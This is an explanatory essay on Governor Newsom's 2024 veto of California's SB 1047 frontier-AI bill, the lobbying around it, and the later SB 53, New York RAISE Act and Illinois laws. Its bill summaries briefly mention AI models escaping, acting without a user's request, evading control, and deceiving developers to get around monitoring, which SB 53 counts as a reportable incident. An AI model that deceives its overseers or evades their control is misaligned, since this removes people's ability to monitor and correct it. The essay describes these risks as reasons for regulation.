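# Was Newsom's veto of SB 1047 a defeat for AI safety advocates?

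## What would SB 1047 have done, and why did Newsom veto it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. It focused more on the companies that train these models than on the people who use them. Both houses of the state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

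Newsom's veto was a defeat for AI safety advocates (people and groups who want rules against catastrophic or existential harm from AI) in the sense that SB 1047 never became law. The standard view soon became that the technology industry had beaten them and that the defeat would probably last. Those two claims are harder to judge, and both depend on what was in the bill and what Newsom objected to.

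### Authors and aims

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Three organisations sponsored it, which in the California legislature means they helped shape and promote it. The first, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is the political arm of the nonprofit behind a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The second, Encode Justice, is a youth-led group that works on AI policy. The third, Economic Security California Action, was instead worried about market power. It argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the cloud computing and large models that smaller firms need.

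### What the final text required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have covered a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power at average cloud prices. It would also have covered companies that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds were set in the bill and could rise only with inflation. According to Encode Justice, no publicly known model was yet large enough to be covered.

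The bill's term for the disasters it aimed at was "critical harm", and it listed four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it
- the same scale of loss from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
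- other harms of comparable gravity

Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Most of the duties began before training. The developer needed cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down promptly, and a written safety and security protocol. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that outsiders had already downloaded. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for dangerous capabilities, how those tests accounted for later modification of the model, and when the developer would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full version on request.

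Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model. It also could not have used the model internally, except for training, evaluation or compliance with the law.

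The bill would also have required each developer, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report. A senior officer would have signed an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any safety incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) or a model acting without a user's request.

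SB 1047 would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers from retaliation for taking concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. This protection was broader than the rest of the bill, because it also covered warnings about models below the size thresholds and cases where the employer had broken no law.

SB 1047 would also have regulated companies that operate very large computing clusters. When a customer used enough capacity to train a covered model, the operator would have had to establish who the customer was, how it was paying and what it intended to do, and be able to cut off its access. The rules applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, which could perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

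The attorney general could sue over any violation, but could seek a fine against a developer only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, that meant up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could also ask a court to order a company to comply, even if the violation was only a missing document and had caused no such harm or threat. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its protocol with those of companies building similar models.

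The bill would also have created two new institutions. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with five members appointed by the governor and four by the legislature, would have approved the agency's thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance. A consortium would have planned CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster to widen access to computing power, but only if a later budget funded the work.

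### Amendments, votes and sides

Amendments in August made the bill less strict. They removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed regulator that would have charged developers fees and reviewed their annual filings. They also replaced a certification under penalty of perjury with an ordinary statement and removed the Labor Commissioner's power to sue. The bill had banned releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can" cause critical harm, and the amendments changed "can" to "will". Some changes expanded oversight instead, bringing the first audits forward from 2028 to 2026 and enlarging the board from five seats to nine. A Senate floor analysis, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), concluded that the Assembly's amendments as a whole "drastically narrow the requirements imposed on developers".

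*Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024) reported that some of this rewriting came from Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would have regulated. Anthropic then wrote that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, according to The Verge's *California legislature passes sweeping AI safety bill*. The concessions did not change the main business coalition's position. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to Assembly members days before the vote, maintained that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill and asked for a national approach.

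Press reports differ on the final count, but the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) records a vote of 48 to 16 for the bill on 28 August. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's version the next day by 30 to 9, according to the bill history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. It had passed its own version by 32 to 1 in May. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house. The Senate vote met that threshold, but the Assembly vote was six short, with 15 members not voting.

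The floor analysis also lists 43 supporters and roughly 160 opponents of the bill. The supporters include AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, several small technology companies, an iron workers' council and the Latino Community Foundation. The opponents include the California Chamber of Commerce, the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress, the startup investor Y Combinator and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. (The Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce appears on both lists.) Most of the opponents were startups. In response to their fears, Wiener said the vast majority of AI startups would have no new duties.

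Neither list contains the largest developers, but KQED's *How California Lawmakers AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* named Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among those lobbying against the bill. Outside the formal lists, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Elon Musk, while Representative Nancy Pelosi opposed it.

### The veto message

In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the case for the bill. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, and he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He also rejected the opposition's argument for leaving the matter to Washington, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. His objections concerned which models the bill covered and what evidence it was based on. He made no specific complaint about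 the audits, the shutdown capability, the incident reports, the whistleblower protections or the penalties.

One of Newsom's objections was that smaller, specialised models might turn out "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones. This is a fair description of the bill's limits, because the agency could change the compute threshold but not the $100 million floor. A cheap model built for, say, biological design would have been exempt however dangerous it was. But this is an odd reason for having no law, since covering small models would require a wider rule, which would have burdened many more of the companies whose innovation Newsom wanted to protect. The bill's supporters also had a reason for starting with the largest models. The Center for AI Safety had told legislators that there were warning signs of novel dangerous capabilities in the next generation of models.

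Newsom concluded from the same premise that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". This is his weakest argument, because it counts against any safety rule that covers only part of a danger, including the narrower AI bills he signed.

Newsom's demand for evidence was a stronger objection. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning a study of what models can do and how fast that is changing. SB 1047 set its threshold at a round number, above every model then known to the public, and Chamber of Progress had accused it of forcing developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats". Someone who wanted proof of danger before regulating could reasonably say that there was none yet. But the bill would have produced some of the missing evidence through recorded tests, published protocols and incident reports. Newsom also argued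 that regulation must keep pace with the technology, but he did not address the bill's yearly revision of its thresholds and guidance. The bill also drew on the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the federal body whose work he held up as the better approach. It required developers to consider the institute's guidance and the state's audit rules to be consistent with it.

On the day of the veto, Newsom's office announced that he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days, on topics such as deepfakes and misinformation. It also announced a group of experts to help the state develop guardrails, starting with the kind of analysis he said the bill lacked. Its leading members were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047 that August, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California,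 Berkeley. Their report and a new bill from Wiener, SB 53, followed in 2025.

### Would a law based on context have worked?

Newsom's central objection was that SB 1047 regulated models by their size, not their use. He said it applied regardless of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. His description of the bill was accurate, since a covered model that only summarised email would still have needed a protocol, an audit and a shutdown plan.

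For many harms, it makes sense to regulate the context in which AI is used. A biased hiring tool does the same kind of damage whatever the size of its model, and the employer using it is easy to find. Most of the critical harms in SB 1047 are different. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon would ask a general-purpose chatbot, and no regulator would have classed that conversation as a high-risk deployment beforehand. Someone who steals a model's weights would not comply with deployment rules such as impact assessments. A model that misbehaves during training or internal testing has no deployment context yet, which is why SB 1047 imposed its first duties at that stage.

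The objection is strongest for critical infrastructure. A rule for AI inside power grids or water systems could prevent accidents there without regulating the email summariser. It would do much less against an attacker outside the grid who uses a general model to break in, and the bill's definition described cyberattacks on infrastructure. So a law based on context could have complemented SB 1047, but could not have replaced it.

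The legislature had considered a law of the kind Newsom described. AB 2930, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have regulated automated tools that make consequential decisions about people. It originally targeted discrimination in employment, housing, finance, insurance and health care. KQED reported that the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed it to employment and that Bauer-Kahan withdrew it, so it never reached Newsom. The bill did not address weapons, cyberattacks or models acting without oversight.

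## Who called the veto a defeat, and was industry pressure the cause?

Reporters, supporters and opponents all described the veto as a defeat for the people behind SB 1047, but they differed on the cause and on how lasting the defeat would be. In ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*, the Associated Press called the veto "a major blow" to efforts to rein in the AI industry and "another win" for big technology companies. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) described Newsom as a "willing partner" of the bill's opponents. MPR News used a more neutral headline that described a split within the industry, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley* (2024).

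These reports did not predict a lasting defeat. The Associated Press quoted Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works with lawmakers, who expected other states to take up similar bills and said "it's not going away". Politico wrote that California's debate was "far from over".

Supporters of the bill blamed the industry more directly. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, called the veto "the result of a tech industry pressure campaign". Aguirre (2024), in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, wrote for the Future of Life Institute that "furious lobbying" showed the companies wanted to be "accountable to no one". The harshest was Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, which argued that Newsom had presidential ambitions and could not risk alienating rich donors. It was also among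 the most pessimistic, calling SB 1047 "the only viable path to AI regulation in the near term".

Others regretted the lost momentum. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told Politico that the bill would have spurred Congress to act and "could have bought us some time". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, began his post on the veto with "It's over", though he allowed for a comeback in the same sentence.

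Opponents of the bill also credited the campaign against it. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, opened *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* with "We won!" and thanked investors such as Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan alongside researchers such as Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li. Fortune (2024) later wrote of a "winning crusade" by Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. The two sides' agreement is weaker evidence of the campaign's influence than it looks, because campaigners who win like to take credit and those who lose would often rather blame money than their own bill.

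### Who said "doomers"?

The word "doomer" came mainly from the bill's critics. Andreessen thanked Newsom for rejecting "safetyism, doomerism, and decline", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*. The technology blog Techdirt listed "AI doomers" among the bill's supporters in *Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse*. In December the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt used the word throughout Techdirt's *2024*, a review of the year that treated SB 1047 as a cautionary tale. At least one supporter, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, also used it when he said the fight had proved that "AI doomers are willing to stand up to Big Tech".

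The Associated Press and Politico reports on the veto did not use the word "defeat". Axios' headline *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) reads like a verdict on the veto, but it is from four months earlier and concerns the departure of Ilya Sutskever, a senior researcher, from OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that industry-funded political groups were still using the label "doomer" to attack opponents.

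### Who disagreed at the time?

Some people thought the advocates had lost only the bill. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047, argued the day after the veto in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that Newsom was "wise to have vetoed the bill" but had clearly not given up on regulation. He cited the other AI bills Newsom had signed and the promise of further rules in the veto message. Ball advised AI safety groups to break SB 1047 into "smaller, more manageable pieces", such as audits, whistleblower protections or transparency requirements. He also warned them not to join a general movement against AI alongside unions and campaigners against misinformation.

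Alexander was sceptical of this advice. He wrote that supporters had already weakened the bill and that the big companies had "just ignored the concessions". He asked Ball to show that some opponents would accept a slightly weaker version. But he still expected a policy victory the next year or soon after.

In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, Carnegie Endowment researchers Kohler and Klaus (2024) recommended keeping the bill's "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own precautions but the law sets a minimum. They thought independent audits could help safety standards develop. They noted that developers already had a duty of reasonable care under the common law, so future debates could focus on what that duty requires. In their view, early drafts of the bill drew needless opposition by including perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal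 language.

The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a "setback" in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). In the same statement, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action attributed the veto to the "enduring power and influence" of the technology industry, and Wiener said "we are not going anywhere". So even people who thought the industry had caused the veto did not necessarily expect the industry to keep winning.

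### The lobbying campaign

Opponents of the bill had money and access to the governor. They hired prominent lobbying firms, and Politico reported that some of the firms' principals had ties to Newsom. Transformer identified one of the lobbyists as Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant who worked for Andreessen Horowitz. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, was among more than half a dozen technology figures who had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against a recall. On 12 September, the National Venture Capital Association asked Newsom for a veto on behalf of hundreds of firms (NVCA, 2024).

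Lobbying spending on this one bill is hard to determine. The Los Angeles Times reported that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying the state in the first half of 2024. But that sum covered dozens of other policies, and the period ended before the legislature's final votes.

Newsom provided some of the best evidence that persuasion mattered. Days before the veto, he said that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was". He told a newspaper that he had stood backstage at a conference in mid-September while two leaders in the field argued for and against signing. The software company Salesforce hosted the conference, and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, is godfather to Newsom's eldest child.

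Supporters also pressed Newsom. KQED's *California Blinks* reported heavy lobbying by industry insiders on both sides. The sponsors counted more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September, and over a hundred Hollywood figures urged him to sign. But few supporters had as much to offer a governor, or to withhold from one, as the investors who opposed the bill.

The same companies had also lobbied the legislature, where they won amendments but lost the votes by wide margins. If industry power explains the veto, there must be a reason it worked better on Newsom than on legislators. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors is "a scary thing" for a politician considering a presidential run. The investor Kim-Mai Cutler said Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill opposed by the industry behind the largest swings in the state's income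 tax revenue. By Cutler's explanation, a governor who has to balance the budget might protect the industry even without being lobbied.

### Congress and Fei-Fei Li

Members of Newsom's own party also objected to the bill. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, first raised her concerns with Wiener in a letter of 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On 15 August she wrote to Newsom with seven other California Democrats: Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They argued that methods for managing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers while neglecting "demonstrable AI risks like misinformation".

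Newsom's veto message also praised the federal government for guarding against "demonstrable risks". The overlap suggests that the letter influenced him or that he already agreed with it. But he did not adopt all of the Democrats' case, since he rejected Lofgren's view that AI safety was a federal matter. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice had attacked that view in August in *Setting the Record Straight*, calling it "frankly surprising" that members of a gridlocked Congress would obstruct a state.

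Transformer noted that Google was a major donor to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna. The donations give them a possible motive for opposing the bill, but do not show that they would otherwise have supported it. Nancy Pelosi, who called the bill "ill informed", may have opposed it partly for reasons unrelated to AI. Politico reported a widespread belief that she wanted to undercut Wiener, a likely rival to her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress.

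Both Pelosi and the eight members cited Fei-Fei Li, whom Newsom later chose to help lead his expert group. Li had written in Fortune that the bill's shutdown requirement would destroy open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify). According to an account that Alexander quotes, neither Li's article nor the politicians' statements mentioned that Li had founded a billion-dollar AI startup with money from Andreessen Horowitz. Li told Politico that it would be "ironic" to write safeguards without involving the people building AI, and that big technology companies had the same conflict of interest.

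Li's argument had some basis in the bill's text. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) called it "more ambiguous" than other disputed claims. A June amendment had limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but another phrase still applied it to any "covered model". The legislature fixed this in the final amendments, so Li's objection no longer applied to the bill Newsom vetoed.

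### The claim that founders could go to jail

Y Combinator made the most notorious claim about SB 1047 when it warned that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The claim rested on the bill's original requirement for certification under penalty of perjury. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* made a similar argument, noting that perjury in California carries up to four years in prison.

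Wiener (2024) called this "categorically false" in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a developer who honestly failed to foresee a disaster would not have committed perjury. Brookings agreed and added that perjury convictions are rare.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied that the bill's text plainly included criminal liability. It conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about purposeful conduct, but argued that executives would have to swear to uncertain judgments about the size of future risks. It said their lawyers would then tell them to list every possible danger, making the documents less useful. This is a reasonable criticism of the perjury clause, but it does not support Y Combinator's claim that failing to predict misuse could be a crime.

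The firm also said that the $100 million threshold would not protect startups, because many of them had raised more than that to train models. But the threshold applied to the cost of training a single model, and a company can raise $100 million without spending that much on one model. Andreessen Horowitz had a financial interest in the question, since its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers. One of its partners, Martin Casado, later told Fortune that as a venture capitalist "clearly I've got a bias".

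These claims probably helped turn startup founders against the bill, but their direct effect on the veto is doubtful. The perjury clause was gone by the time Newsom decided, and he did not mention jail in his veto message.

Stock prices are a rough check on the larger warning that SB 1047 would devastate the industry. Alexander reported that prediction markets gave the bill a 33 percent chance of passing on the day before the veto. If investors had expected it to do serious damage, the veto should have raised AI stocks by about a third of that damage. Shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the NASDAQ. This is weak evidence about small private companies, although Alexander argued that harm to them would have hurt Nvidia, which sells them chips.

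### What did the public want?

Most polls found the bill popular, but both sides commissioned or promoted polls that suited them. In June a Politico newsletter, *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), reported 77 percent support among likely voters. David Binder Research conducted the poll for the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored the bill. The sponsors later listed "77% of California voters" as part of their coalition. Fortune (2024) reported a YouGov poll with nearly 80 percent support nationally. Opponents released their own poll, which Alexander called biased because its question described the bill in hostile terms.

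A later poll deserves more trust because people on both sides worked on the question. Mowshowitz wrote that the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, agreed on neutral wording with Ball and randomised the order of the arguments for and against. Californians supported the bill by 62 to 25 percent, compared with 59 to 20 in the institute's previous poll, so the change in wording made little difference.

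This kind of support may not have put much pressure on Newsom. Mowshowitz accepted that most voters had hardly thought about the issue. A governor risks little by vetoing a popular bill that few voters are following, especially when the donors who oppose it are watching closely.

### Critics without a stake, and companies in favour

Some opponents had no obvious financial reason to fear the bill. Researchers at Caltech argued that it would be "virtually impossible" to guarantee a model's safety, although Brookings noted that the version they criticised did not demand certainty. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, had an interest in open source, though a different one from a venture capital fund's. It supported AI regulation in general but thought this bill would shut out people who build on open-source models. Its president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call that a developer who had done the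 proper tests could still be liable after someone else modified the model.

These critics show that Newsom could have found serious objections without relying on the largest companies, but not that he acted on those objections. He did not discuss open source, Mozilla's main concern, in his message.

The industry was also divided. Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill, Anthropic gave it qualified support, and the sponsors counted more than 120 employees of leading AI companies on their side. It is therefore more accurate to say that a powerful part of the industry got its way than that the whole industry defeated the public.

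### Would Newsom have vetoed it anyway?

Newsom had long been cautious about restricting new technology. In 2023 he vetoed a bill requiring human operators in heavy driverless trucks, and he vetoed a similar one the day before SB 1047. Politico called the SB 1047 veto one of his "least surprising moves of the year", and SiliconANGLE (2024) said it was "not a surprise". But the prediction markets' 33 percent suggests that the outcome was less certain than it seemed afterwards.

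Newsom did not always side with the industry. In 2024 he signed a law against "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of the trade group Chamber of Progress, whose members include Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple. In 2022 he had signed a children's privacy law that another trade group, NetChoice, challenged in court. But these laws regulated how companies treated children who used their existing products, and he seems to have been more protective of technologies in which he thought California needed to lead.

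Newsom's stated reasons do not settle whether industry pressure caused the veto. Alexander thought nobody believed the bill should fail because it left out small models. Techdirt, which considered SB 1047 a terrible bill, also doubted that this omission was its main problem. Techdirt's doubt carries more weight because it was happy with the veto and had no reason to discredit it.

Newsom's conduct before the veto also casts doubt on whether he wanted a better version of the bill. When he vetoed the second truck bill, he said he had offered amendments that its backers refused. But Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office on SB 1047 while it was in the legislature. If that is right, Newsom made little effort to get a bill he could sign.

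Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, told KQED that a governor who cannot judge a bill's technical effects, and who hears many people in the industry call it dangerous, decides that a veto is safer. If that explains this veto, Newsom could have been sincere and the lobbying could still have influenced him.

The public evidence cannot show what Newsom would have done without the campaign, but it does show that he was open to persuasion, that opponents had unusual access to him, and that he already worried about harming the industry. Industry influence was probably a major cause of the veto, but much of it came from tax revenue and personal ties that long predated SB 1047. The false claims and the lobbying budget mattered less than the angriest accounts suggest. A better test of his motives would be whether he signed a narrower bill on the same subject.

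## How much of SB 1047 returned in SB 53 and the RAISE Act?

Some people expected the veto to hurt later bills too. One supporter of SB 1047 feared that other states would not copy a failed bill and that nobody would try again, because vetoed bills tend to disappear unless a powerful interest group keeps pushing them. Anton Leicht, in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*, worried that compute thresholds might be "politically damaged" because opponents of any later bill could quote Newsom's criticism of such thresholds. He also predicted that "any future fight will be harder", since the opponents of regulation were now organised.

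Less than two years after the veto, California, New York and Illinois all had laws on frontier models. These laws kept much of what SB 1047 would have required companies to disclose, but few of its other requirements for companies.

### The expert group and SB 53

The expert group that Newsom announced on the day of the veto published its final report on 17 June 2025. The report did not endorse a particular bill. It recommended the "trust, but verify" approach that Kohler and Klaus of the Carnegie Endowment had favoured in 2024, with enough disclosure for outsiders to check companies' precautions. It also supplied some of the evidence Newsom had asked for. The report said that evidence of models helping novices with weapons of mass destruction, and of developers losing control of models, had grown since its March draft.

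The group advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. It compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer, and argued that developers should have to share their own risk assessments. It suggested mandatory incident reports from developers, voluntary ones from users, and whistleblower protection that might cover reports of dangers that aren't illegal. It also warned against relying on a single threshold, especially one based on a company's size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models.

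Senator Scott Wiener used the report to expand SB 53, which until then had dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a public computing cluster he had also proposed in SB 1047. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the amendments on 9 July, about a week after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation. Under the amendments, the largest companies would have to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, and report the most serious incidents within 15 days.

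Later amendments weakened SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists 13 ways in which Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". He dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. He raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Companies would send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, instead of publishing them. The attorney general lost the power to adjust which developers the law covered, and cities and counties lost the power to pass their own rules on the subject.

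Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only qualified support, endorsed SB 53. It welcomed disclosure rules in place of "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further. This was a softer position than the Chamber's in 2024, when it said no amendment could fix SB 1047. The three groups wanted 60 days to correct violations and argued that a $1 million fine was excessive for a paperwork error. They also objected that the bill was too lenient on small developers of dangerous models, and quoted the expert group's warning about company size.

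The Senate gave SB 53 final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he described it as a blueprint for other states.

Newsom's signing of SB 53 casts doubt on two of his reasons for vetoing SB 1047, because the new law shares the features he objected to. It selects models by the computing power used to train them, regardless of where people deploy them, and it leaves out small, specialised models. His demand for evidence is more credible, since he now had an expert report and more worrying test results. But SB 53 also imposed much lighter duties and had the support of a leading developer, so his signing it fits equally well with the view that he had mainly wanted to avoid burdening the industry.

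### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its Senate sponsor compared it to requiring seatbelts and airbags in cars (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*).

The version of the RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) resembled SB 1047 more closely than SB 53 did. It barred large developers from using or releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its list of safety incidents closely followed SB 1047's, and developers had the same 72 hours to report them. The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as SB 1047's for a model that cost $100 million to train. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a violation.

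Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reported that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explained that the changes replaced much of the bill's text with California's. They also removed the ban on unsafe deployment and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

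The RAISE Act contained neither annual audits nor whistleblower protections when New York's legislature passed it in June. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) mistakenly attributes their loss to Hochul's later amendments.

New York also went further than California in some respects. It kept the 72-hour deadline and created an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the law. Large developers must register with this office, disclose their main owners and pay its costs. The office can write rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, so it could expand disclosure without a new law. Its funding and supervisory role resemble those of the Frontier Model Division, the regulator that Wiener dropped from SB 1047.

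### Illinois and the return of audits

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled largely on the California and New York laws. It also requires an annual independent audit, a first for a state according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026).

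### The three texts compared

The table compares the version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the amended RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power; some fine-tuned models | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning; no cost test | Same as SB 53, if developed, deployed or operating in New York |
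| Companies | Any developer of a covered model; operators of very large computing clusters | Main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million; basic duties for smaller ones | Same revenue test; exempts academic research at New York universities |
| Safety plan | Written before training; detailed enough for outsiders to check compliance | Published framework, reviewed yearly | Published framework, described "in detail" and reviewed yearly |
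| Duty to act on risk | Take reasonable care; no release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Follow the company's own framework | Follow the company's own framework |
| Shutdown | Must be able to shut down copies under its control | None | None |
| Audits | Independent, every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
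| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents | No provision |
| Maximum fines | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%; only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation; large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million; large developers only |
| Liability | Attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders | Attorney general can seek fines; employees can sue over retaliation | Attorney general can seek fines; no private right to sue |
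| Regulator | Government Operations Agency and Board of Frontier Models | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Department of Technology advises on definitions | Office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act also define disaster differently from SB 1047. They address "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. SB 1047 set its damage threshold at $500 million. The newer definition covers models that give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Unlike SB 1047, it does not specifically cover a person who uses a model's instructions to attack a power grid.

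SB 53 also defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. SB 1047 would have required a company to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, stolen weights or loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The developer must report this even if no one has been hurt, as long as it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

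### From reasonable care to keeping promises

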